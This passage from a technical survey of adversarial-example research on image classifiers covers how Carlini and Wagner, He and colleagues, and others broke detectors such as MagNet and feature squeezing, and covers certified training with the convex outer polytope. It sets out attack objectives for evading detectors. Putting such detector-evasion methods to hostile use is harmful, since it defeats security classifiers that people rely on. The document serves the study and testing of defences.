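The C&W attack lowers the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the target's logit. For the second image this gap is 10 − 4 = 6, so the attack has not yet succeeded on G. The 10 comes from the detector, so following the gradient now lowers the detector's score. For the third image the gap is 3 − 4 = −1, so the attack has fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack needs no separate step to evade detection because "adversarial" is one of the non-target classes.

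Carlini and Wagner built G from logits and kept it close to linear because gradient descent works poorly on functions that flatten out. They ran into this problem with the dropout detector, whose measure U uses probabilities. When they put U into a similar formula, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples, a result that alone would have made the defence look fairly strong. They then sampled many copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and searched for an image that every copy would assign to the target class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

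### How the ten schemes fared

Carlini and Wagner first tested a zero-knowledge attacker, who ran the C&W attack on the classifier alone. Six of the ten schemes proved much weaker than their proposers had believed. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10. Against the C&W attack it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of legitimate images. Li and Li's inner-layer detector, which combines several tests and rejects an image that fails any of them, rejected 92% of legitimate MNIST images and 98% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images. The batch test of Grosse and colleagues could not distinguish 100 C&W examples from clean MNIST images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000.

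The perfect-knowledge attacker then attacked each detector directly. Carlini and Wagner counted a detector as beaten only when it did no better than guessing, even if the defender was willing to reject half of all legitimate images. This was a demanding standard, since a real defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%. They evaded all ten schemes, so the table compares how much larger the changes had to be, giving the mean L2 distortion as a multiple of that for an undefended network.

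| Scheme | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Network on an inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | Not tested | 1.34 |
| Principal components (three schemes) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Batch test (Grosse and colleagues) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | 1.86 | 1.0 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | 1.80 | About 5 |
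| Blurring (Li and Li) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Blurring failed because averaging over blocks of pixels is the same as adding a layer to the network, and an attacker can compute gradients through it like any other layer.

Only the density and dropout detectors gave much resistance. To evade the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that disappeared once an image scored higher than half the training set. On MNIST, this raised the mean L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which they thought people would begin to notice the changes. It is also more than the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so some attacks might change the digit itself. The density detector was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density score for their false class than the original images had for their true class.

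Dropout raised the distortion to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible, but Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. The attacker cannot predict which units dropout will turn off, so the image has to fool many versions of the network at once. This makes a white-box attack nearly as hard as an attack on a network whose weights are unknown.

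Carlini and Wagner simulated a limited-knowledge attacker by splitting the training data, attacking a model trained on one half, and testing the resulting adversarial examples on a model trained on the other. Against the extra-class detector on MNIST, 98% of the attacks transferred, at a mean L2 distortion of 5.3. The same procedure on undefended networks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.1. Hiding the parameters forced the attacker to make larger changes whether or not the detector was present. For the dropout defence on MNIST, 90% of the attacks transferred, and raising the distortion to 4.23 increased this to 98%.

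Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST against attackers who did not know about it, but this success came from a peculiarity of the dataset. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly black, and the lowest-ranked principal components consist mostly of these pixels. The detector was in effect detecting grey pixels in the margin, which an attacker can avoid creating. CIFAR-10 images have no such margin, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on that dataset.

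Their results are somewhat uncertain because they had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes, which had no public code. They found Metzen and colleagues' detector very hard to train, so the original may have been better than their copy. They also set no perturbation budget and instead judged whether people could see the changes. Neither point matters much for CIFAR-10, where all the attacks produced invisible changes. Combining weak detectors did not produce a strong defense either, as He and colleagues found for feature squeezing and for an ensemble of three detectors.

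### MagNet

A network that learns from attacked images may recognise only the attacks it has seen. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, therefore trained their defence on clean images alone. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input by way of a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits copies digits well and other images badly. The reconstruction error,

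E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖ₚ

thus gives a rough measure of how far x lies from the manifold of natural images. MagNet rejects an image if E(x) exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen used p = 1 and p = 2 on MNIST, and set each threshold so that it rejected at most 0.1% of a set of legitimate images.

CIFAR-10 needed a more sensitive test, which compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for the autoencoder's copy. For a natural image the two should be almost the same. If P and Q are the two sets of class probabilities and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

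JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

It is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they move apart. But softmax can hide differences between logits. With two classes, logits of (20, 0) and (10, 0) both give the first class a probability of more than 99.99%. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the probabilities become 88% and 73%. They used one detector with T = 10 and another with T = 40.

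An image that passes every test goes to the reformer, another autoencoder, and the classifier receives only the reformer's copy. If a small perturbation has moved the image slightly off the manifold, the copy should lie closer to the manifold. Detectors catch large perturbations, which raise the reconstruction error, and the reformer may remove the small ones that detectors miss.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet with static attacks that targeted only the classifier. They counted an attacked image as handled correctly if MagNet rejected it or gave it the right label.

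| Test images | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| C&W, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

They also raised the confidence setting κ of the L2 attack, up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. MagNet handled more than 99% of the MNIST examples and more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 examples at every setting.

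Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet was secure against white-box attacks. When they ran the C&W attack through the reformer, it succeeded every time. They claimed security against a grey-box attacker, whom they defined as also knowing MagNet's structure and training set. As in cryptography, this defense relied on a random secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each image. Meng and Chen trained eight together, with a loss term that favored different reconstructions of the same image.

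MagNet's grey-box test was narrower than the paper's claim. It used only CIFAR-10 and attacks at the lowest confidence, κ = 0. It also removed the detectors and kept only the reformer, because the existing C&W attack could handle only one network. Accuracy was at most 0.1% when the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they used different ones. When the defender chose at random among eight autoencoders, accuracy was about 81%.

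The last figure is almost entirely explained by how often the defender picks a different autoencoder from the attacker's. This happens seven times in eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%. The test therefore showed that an example made for one autoencoder rarely fooled another. Meng and Chen recognised that a real attacker would try to fool all of them at once, and expected this to become harder as the collection grew, but they did not test such an attacker.

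### The attack with 32 autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out this attack in November 2017. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that they trained for the defender, and looked for a single image that would get past all 32. If Rⱼ is the j-th reformer, Dⱼ the j-th detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, the attack minimises

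‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first term keeps the change small. The second is the usual C&W loss, computed on every reformer's copy of the image, and pushes the classifier to give each copy the target label t. The third penalises the image for every detector that would reject it, and is zero when the image passes them all. A binary search finds c and d together.

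Carlini and Wagner left some margin for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's. They set κ to 1 instead of 0 and chose detector thresholds that would reject 1% of legitimate images, though they assumed the defender's would reject only 0.1%. An image that passed their stricter detectors was therefore likely to pass the defender's. They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on each of the first 1,000 test images, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class.

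| Dataset | Network | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, but almost never stopped the attack. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned their attack's settings, and expected that tuning would make the changes smaller.

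Keeping the parameters secret did not help because autoencoders trained for the same task on similar data behave alike. An example that barely fools one autoencoder may depend on that autoencoder's quirks, which would explain why Meng and Chen saw so little transfer. An image that fools 32 at once must depend mostly on weaknesses they share, and a 33rd autoencoder is likely to have the same weaknesses. By contrast, knowing 32 randomly chosen cryptographic keys reveals nothing about the next one. To get the same protection, MagNet would need autoencoders that all copy natural images faithfully but have unrelated weaknesses, which its training did not produce.

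The same paper covers APE-GAN, which also cleans images before classification but uses a generative adversarial network, trained on FGSM examples, instead of an autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks made without knowledge of MagNet

The November attack did not overturn Meng and Chen's results for static attacks, but Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) challenged these too in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They used EAD, the elastic-net attack that Sharma and Chen had used against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. At each step, EAD restores any pixel whose change is below a cut-off and shrinks the other changes by the cut-off amount, so that only the pixels that matter most stay altered. Lu and colleagues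 ran EAD on the undefended classifier, as an attacker unaware of MagNet would, and then passed the results to MagNet.

At the best settings Lu and colleagues tried, untargeted EAD succeeded on 90.2% of MNIST images and 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The L2 version of the C&W attack succeeded on 10% and 52%. They then tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding Jensen-Shannon detectors on MNIST lowered EAD's best success rate to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 made MagNet better against the C&W attack but worse against EAD, which then succeeded on 94.3% of MNIST images and 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

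This evidence is weaker than that from the November attack. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Meng and Chen's results and had to attack a copy they trained themselves. The copy was clearly less robust than the original, since the C&W attack succeeded on half the CIFAR-10 images, while Meng and Chen had reported an attack success rate below 20% at every confidence setting. The headline figures also come from the best of many settings, which an attacker unaware of MagNet could not have known to choose. The size of the changes is also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues report a smaller mean L1 distance than mean L2 distance for several of the MNIST attacks. This is impossible for the same images unless the two distances use different scales.

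Still, both attacks used the same copy on MNIST, and one succeeded nine times as often as the other, so a poor copy alone does not explain the difference. Meng and Chen had taken MagNet's success against several attacks not used to train it as a sign that it would generalise to others. The EAD results count against that inference. The targeted attacks in the 32-autoencoder experiment succeeded almost every time, which directly refutes the grey-box claim. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who claims a defence is safe while its parameters stay secret should first train a second copy and attack it.

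## Feature squeezing and combined detectors, 2017 to 2018

One of MagNet's detectors compares a classifier's predictions for an image with its predictions for an autoencoder's copy of that image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, independently proposed a similar test that makes the copy with simple, fixed image operations and needs no training. They reasoned that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Removing some detail turns many slightly different images into the same one. A legitimate image should still get nearly the same prediction as before, while an adversarial example should lose the fine changes it depends on.

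### The squeezers and the score

Xu and colleagues call these operations squeezers. The simplest, bit-depth reduction, rounds each pixel value v to one of 2ⁱ evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1:

v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With i = 1, values below 0.5 become 0 (black) and the rest become 1 (white). If an attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3, rounding erases the change when a nearly black pixel rises from 0.1 to 0.4 or a nearly white one falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A pixel that rises from 0.35 to 0.65 does cross the cut-off, but few MNIST pixels start close enough to it.

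Colour photographs lose too much detail under such harsh rounding, so the detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use 5 bits, which gives 32 levels about 0.032 apart. A change of 8/255 (0.031) usually moves a pixel to the next level, so it survives the rounding.

Rounding also doesn't help against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. The median filter counters these by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If an attacker turns one pixel white in a black area, the 3 × 3 window around it contains eight zeros and a one, so the median is 0. The third squeezer, non-local means, finds patches in a wider area that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them, which cancels noise but preserves edges.

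If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and qⱼ(x) is the image after the j-th squeezer, the detection score is

s(x) = max over j of ‖g(x) − g(qⱼ(x))‖₁

The score is 0 if squeezing leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. With two classes, a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7) scores 1.2. Xu and colleagues took the largest distance across squeezers because a defender does not know in advance which squeezer will undo a given attack. The drawback is that a legitimate image's score also comes from whichever squeezer changes its class probabilities most.

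They advised against using a squeezer without this comparison, because an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look plain grey, but 1-bit rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector with eleven static attacks, each run on 100 images per dataset. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the legitimate images used for training exceeded it, then measured false positives on other images.

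| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing hardly affects predictions on MNIST but often disturbs them on colour images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more than half of the total probability has to move between classes before the detector rejects an image. The reported detection rates are probably a little too high, since Xu and colleagues chose each combination of squeezers after trying several on the same attacks.

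The detector did worse than its averages against some of the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples, at an L∞ budget of 0.016, and 55.0% of those from an iterative version of FGSM, at 0.008. On ImageNet it caught 43.4% and 64.4%, at half those budgets. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers are better suited to small changes, and that these attacks make larger changes than the C&W attacks do. A later test in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* fits that explanation. On SVHN, feature squeezing caught 10.4% of PGD examples at an L∞ budget of 8/255, while rejecting 5.1% of legitimate images. But *KoALA* (2025) reports low detection of both FGSM and C&W examples on CIFAR-10 at only 2/255, so the size of the changes may not fully explain the poor results.

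The detection rate also depends heavily on how many false alarms the defender will accept. To compare their detector with MagNet, Xu and colleagues lowered its false positive rate to match MagNet's, which was 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. At those rates, feature squeezing detected 78.8% of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with 95.6% for MagNet, and 61.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for MagNet. An earlier note by the same researchers, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported 87.5% detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the median filter alone. That test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and the detector rejected 20.3% of the clean ones.

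Squeezing takes little computation, and a defender can add it to a network that has already had adversarial training. On MNIST, under a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.4, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 14.8% accuracy, an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding had 87.6%, and the PGD-trained network with rounding had 94.2%. However, the attacker in this test did not know about the rounding.

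### The attack of June 2017

He and colleagues attacked an early version of the detector, which used rounding and a median filter, with untargeted attacks on about 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first attacked each squeezer separately. The median filter was easy to attack because, like Li and Li's blurring, it works as an extra layer of the network. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 filter even reduced the mean L2 distortion they needed from 1.38 to 0.61, perhaps because a window that large erases much of a thin pen stroke.

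Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. He and colleagues ran the C&W attack on the network without the rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose to 3.86 with 1-bit rounding but was only 1.69 with 2-bit rounding, so nearly all the protection came from reducing the images to black and white.

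The attack succeeded against the full detector on every image. It followed gradients through the original image and the median-filtered one, and left the rounded image out of the gradient but included it in the score. It accepted a result only if that score was below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu and colleagues had found best on MNIST.

| Defence | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
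| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the detection score | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original photographs. The detector therefore scored the adversarial images as less suspicious than the originals, and a lower threshold would not have solved the problem.

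In the CIFAR-10 column, the two defences together seem easier to beat than rounding alone, which is almost impossible. To beat the combined detector, an image must fool the classifier and get nearly the same prediction after rounding. Unless two classes are almost tied, the rounded image is then misclassified too, so the unrounded image also beats rounding alone. The smallest change that beats rounding therefore cannot be much larger than the smallest change that beats the combination.

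The attack on rounding alone must have missed better solutions. Its 0.945 is an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs, and the attack on the combination shows that the true figure is probably no more than about 0.6. With no gradient through the rounding step, He and colleagues relied on finding a suitable image by chance. The gradient from the median-filtered branch may have steered the attack on the combination towards changes that also survive rounding. When they searched only among images that were already rounded, they needed a distortion of 2.32 for the same squeezer. Later attackers usually substitute an approximate gradient for the missing one.

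On MNIST, adding the median filter and the score to 1-bit rounding appears to raise the distortion an attacker needs by 23%, but both of the distortions compared are upper limits, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

### The reply from Xu and colleagues

The conference version of *Feature Squeezing*, published in February 2018, includes an adaptive test that uses He and colleagues' code. The test covers only MNIST because Xu and colleagues had no differentiable version of non-local means. The detectors in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results therefore had no adaptive test.

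The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images when the size of the change was unlimited, compared with 100% for He and colleagues. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to their more accurate classifier and to their threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. They also argued that success without a limit shows little, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing the image. The largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 in the successful untargeted examples. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks on none.

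An attack that minimises L2 distance and is then clipped to the L∞ budget is a weaker test than one that searches within that budget from the start. The low success rate is still plausible for MNIST, because a change of 0.3 cannot move most pixels across the cut-off, but it is no reason to expect similar protection on photographs.

Xu and colleagues also proposed making the detector unpredictable by drawing the cut-off for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They then tested this against an attacker who searched for images that work at cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The success rates below are for attacks with no limit on how much they change the image.

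| Attacker's target | Fixed cut-off | Random cut-off | Random cut-off, attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next class in order | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The class the network thinks least likely | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The randomness helped much less once the attacker expected it, and in the last row it did not help at all. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach against MagNet to fool 32 autoencoders at once. But the prepared attacker had to change the images more. The mean L2 distortion of the untargeted examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues judged many of the images unrecognisable or suspicious.

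### Stronger versions of ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker can evade feature squeezing without modeling the detector. They kept the classifiers, squeezers and thresholds of Xu and colleagues, and raised the confidence setting κ of the C&W and EAD attacks or the perturbation budget of iterative FGSM. A high-confidence adversarial example lies well inside the region that the network assigns to the wrong class, so squeezing is less likely to move it back. When it stays there, the predictions before and after squeezing agree and the detection score stays low.

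The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset. Success means fooling both the classifier and the detector.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W, κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | C&W, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 40 | 97% | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Iterative FGSM | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
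| CIFAR-10 | C&W, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, κ = 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, κ = 70 | 100% | 2.67 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM | 100% | 1.83 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues used κ = 10, so their high detection rates for C&W examples depended partly on a setting that an attacker can change without knowing anything about the defence.

### Whether the changes are still small

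An L∞ distance above 0.9 is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that one pixel went from black to white or that the whole image changed. The iterative FGSM examples on MNIST are closer to the second case. Their mean L2 distance is 10.17, more than twice the 4.8 that random noise produced on Goodfellow's image of a 4. Sharma and Chen concede that the distortion is obvious, so these examples are poor evidence against the defence.

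The EAD examples are harder to judge. At κ = 40 the changes to an image add up to 26.5, about as much as turning 27 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The L2 distance of 3.80 again exceeds the gap between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so a few images may now show a different digit. Sharma and Chen looked at the images and judged the distortion minimal. Warren He and colleagues said the same of their MNIST examples, which had a mean L2 distance of 4.76. Xu and colleagues measured the same distance for ordinary iterative FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but that attack spreads the change over half the image. To defeat 1-bit rounding, an attacker has to push pixels across the cut-off, which takes a change of at least 0.5 for a black pixel. The MNIST attacks therefore show that the detector fails against concentrated changes, but they do little to challenge its resistance at the usual L∞ budget.

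The evidence against the detector is much stronger on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues needed an L2 distance of only 0.601, about a third of the 1.74 produced by changing every value in an image by 8/255, the usual budget. Sharma and Chen's iterative FGSM examples had an L∞ distance of about 18/255, more than double that budget.

Neither study tested an informed attacker with a fixed L∞ budget on the colour datasets. Yu, Hu and colleagues did in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), which compared feature squeezing with their own detector. Their attacker minimised the classifier's loss for the target class plus the L1 distance for each of the three squeezers, using an approximate gradient for rounding and non-local means. At an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%, detection fell from 73.7% to at most 0.2% on ImageNet, and from 89.2% to at most 2.1% on CIFAR-10. Yu and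 colleagues acknowledge that a budget of 0.1 often produces visible distortion. They also ran ImageNet attacks that ignored the detector, at a smaller budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). Feature squeezing caught 75.8% of the examples made with the usual PGD loss, but only 33.6% of those made with the C&W loss.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) tested individual squeezers against attacks that targeted ImageNet classifiers together with tools that explain their predictions. The detection rate of a 3 × 3 filter fell from about 99% to between 3.4% and 16.5% when the attack was adapted. Non-local means still detected between 29.4% and 51.7% of the adapted attacks.

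### Why combining detectors adds so little

He et al. tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one in three cases, including feature squeezing. Another case was an ensemble by Abbasi and Gagné, in which one classifier handles all ten MNIST digits and 20 specialists each handle a subset. The subsets reflect which digits FGSM tends to confuse, and disagreement among the classifiers suggests an attack. He et al. attacked the ensemble by adding up the C&W losses of every classifier able to output the target digit. In every case they found an image that all of these classifiers agreed on, at a mean L2 distortion of 2.50. They describe this as 81% more than an undefended network requires, but they appear to be comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one, which would exaggerate the defence's benefit.

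The last case He and colleagues tested combined three detectors not designed to work together: the separate network of Gong and colleagues, the inner-layer network of Metzen and colleagues, and the density score of Feinman and colleagues. The system rejected an image if any of the three did. He and colleagues took the highest of the three outputs so that they could treat the detectors as one and use the construction that merges a detector with its classifier. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

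To find out why the increase was so small, they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and ran them past the other two.

| Examples made against | Fooled Gong and colleagues' | Fooled Metzen and colleagues' | Fooled Feinman and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

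The density score added almost no protection, since more than 90% of the examples made against either of the other detectors already passed it. About half the examples made against one of those two detectors also fooled the other. An attacker who has fooled one detector has therefore often fooled another, and can use the gradient of any detector that still rejects the image to adjust it until it passes. Fooling all three together required about 1.6 times the distortion needed against an undefended network, compared with 1.34 times for the strongest of the three in Carlini and Wagner's separate tests.

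Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* that larger and more varied ensembles might do better. They trained 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Each classifier learned from images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or compression. Against attackers who did not know about the ensemble, more classifiers and more variety usually meant fewer errors. When the attacker did know, the ensemble's error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than an undefended network's, and no lower at the smallest budget. Those informed attacks used only FGSM, so an iterative attack would probably have reduced the advantage further.

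## Training with the convex outer polytope, 2017 to 2018

Attackers beat the detectors by searching harder than the defenders had, and PGD training works only if no other search does much better than PGD. Wong and Kolter (2017) replaced the search with a calculation in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their method calculates an upper limit on the damage that any change within the budget could do, and trains the network to keep that limit low. If the correct class stays ahead even at the limit, the calculation proves that the image has no adversarial example within the budget. This proof is called a certificate.

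### The set of reachable outputs

The original method covers networks that alternate linear layers with ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes an input ẑ and outputs z = max(0, ẑ). The adversarial polytope, as Wong and Kolter call it, is the set of all logit vectors the network can produce when each pixel of an image x changes by at most ε. For each wrong class t, the margin is the logit of the true class minus the logit of t. The network is robust on x if, for every t, the smallest margin in the polytope is above zero.

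Finding that smallest margin is hard because the set of reachable outputs is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of them may pass through outputs that no allowed image produces. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose the set in a larger, convex one with flat faces. Minimising the margin over this outer set is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

To build the outer set they need a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on each unit's input. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. If ℓ is at least 0, the output always equals the input. Neither case needs any approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, because the attacker may be able to switch it on or off. Wong and Kolter then replace the bent line z = max(0, ẑ) with the triangle

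z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The triangle's corners are (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). If ℓ = −1 and u = 1, a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5.

The triangles contain every input-output pair the real units can produce, so the smallest margin in the linear program is never above the true smallest margin. A positive result is therefore a certificate, but a negative one is inconclusive because the worst point in the outer set may be one that no allowed image produces.

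### One backward pass instead of a linear program

Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class during training, and repeating this as the weights change, would take far too long. Wong and Kolter avoid this with duality. Every minimisation linear program has a dual maximisation problem, and any allowed solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They write down one such solution directly, and computing it resembles the backward pass that ordinary training uses to find gradients.

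Number the layers so that the image is z₁ = x and each layer computes ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. Let c be a list with 1 for the true class, −1 for class t and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is c multiplied by the logits. Starting with vₖ = c at the output, the calculation works back to the image:

v̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀvᵢ₊₁, then vᵢ = Dᵢv̂ᵢ

Dᵢ multiplies each unit's entry by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ) if it is unstable. The lower limit on the margin is then

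J = Σ bᵢᵀvᵢ₊₁ + xᵀv̂₁ − ε‖v̂₁‖₁ − Σ |ℓ| · max(0, −v), with the last sum over the unstable units

The first two terms give the margin of a linear network in which each unstable unit is replaced by a line through the origin with slope u/(u − ℓ). The third is the most that an L∞ attacker can lower the output of a linear function, as in the 784-pixel example at the start. The fourth corrects for unstable units whose output lowers the margin. The worst case for such a unit is the top edge of its triangle, which is parallel to the line through the origin and lies above it. Units whose output raises the margin need no correction, because the line through the origin already lies on or below their real output.

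Any line with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit for a unit of the second kind. Using the same slope for both kinds keeps the whole pass linear, but a different slope might give a tighter bound.

The limits ℓ and u come from the same procedure. The inputs to the first hidden layer are linear functions of the image, so the most each one can move in either direction is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Using those limits, the method treats each unit in the second hidden layer as the network's output and computes J for it and for its negative, then does the same for the third layer. Loose limits in an early layer widen the triangles in later ones, so errors tend to build up with depth.

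### Two cases to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, which starts at 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. Only one unit can be positive at a time, so the margin equals 1.5 − |x| and its true minimum is 0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, tracks only the range of each unit. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the method subtracts 1 for each unit and gives a lower limit of −0.5, as if both units could output 1 at the same time.

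For the polytope, both units have ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the top edges of the triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, which gives the exact answer, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The backward pass starts with −1 at both units and multiplies it by ½. The two contributions to v̂₁ are −½ and +½, which cancel, so the attacker's term is 0. The correction is ½ for each unit, so J = 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5.

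The second network has a margin of 0.25 + max(0, x) − max(0, x), where two separate units compute the same function. Their real outputs always cancel, so the true minimum is 0.25. But the triangles constrain each unit separately, so at x = 0 they allow the first to output 0 while the second outputs 0.5, which gives a lower limit of −0.25.

| Margin | True minimum | Interval arithmetic | Polytope |
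|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 + max(0, x) − max(0, x) | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The second network is perfectly robust, but neither method can certify it. The polytope accounts for how each unit depends on the image, but it allows two units with the same input to give different outputs.

### Training on the bound

To train the network, Wong and Kolter compute a limit Jₜ for each wrong class t and put these limits into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the real margins:

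loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−Jₜ)), summed over the wrong classes t

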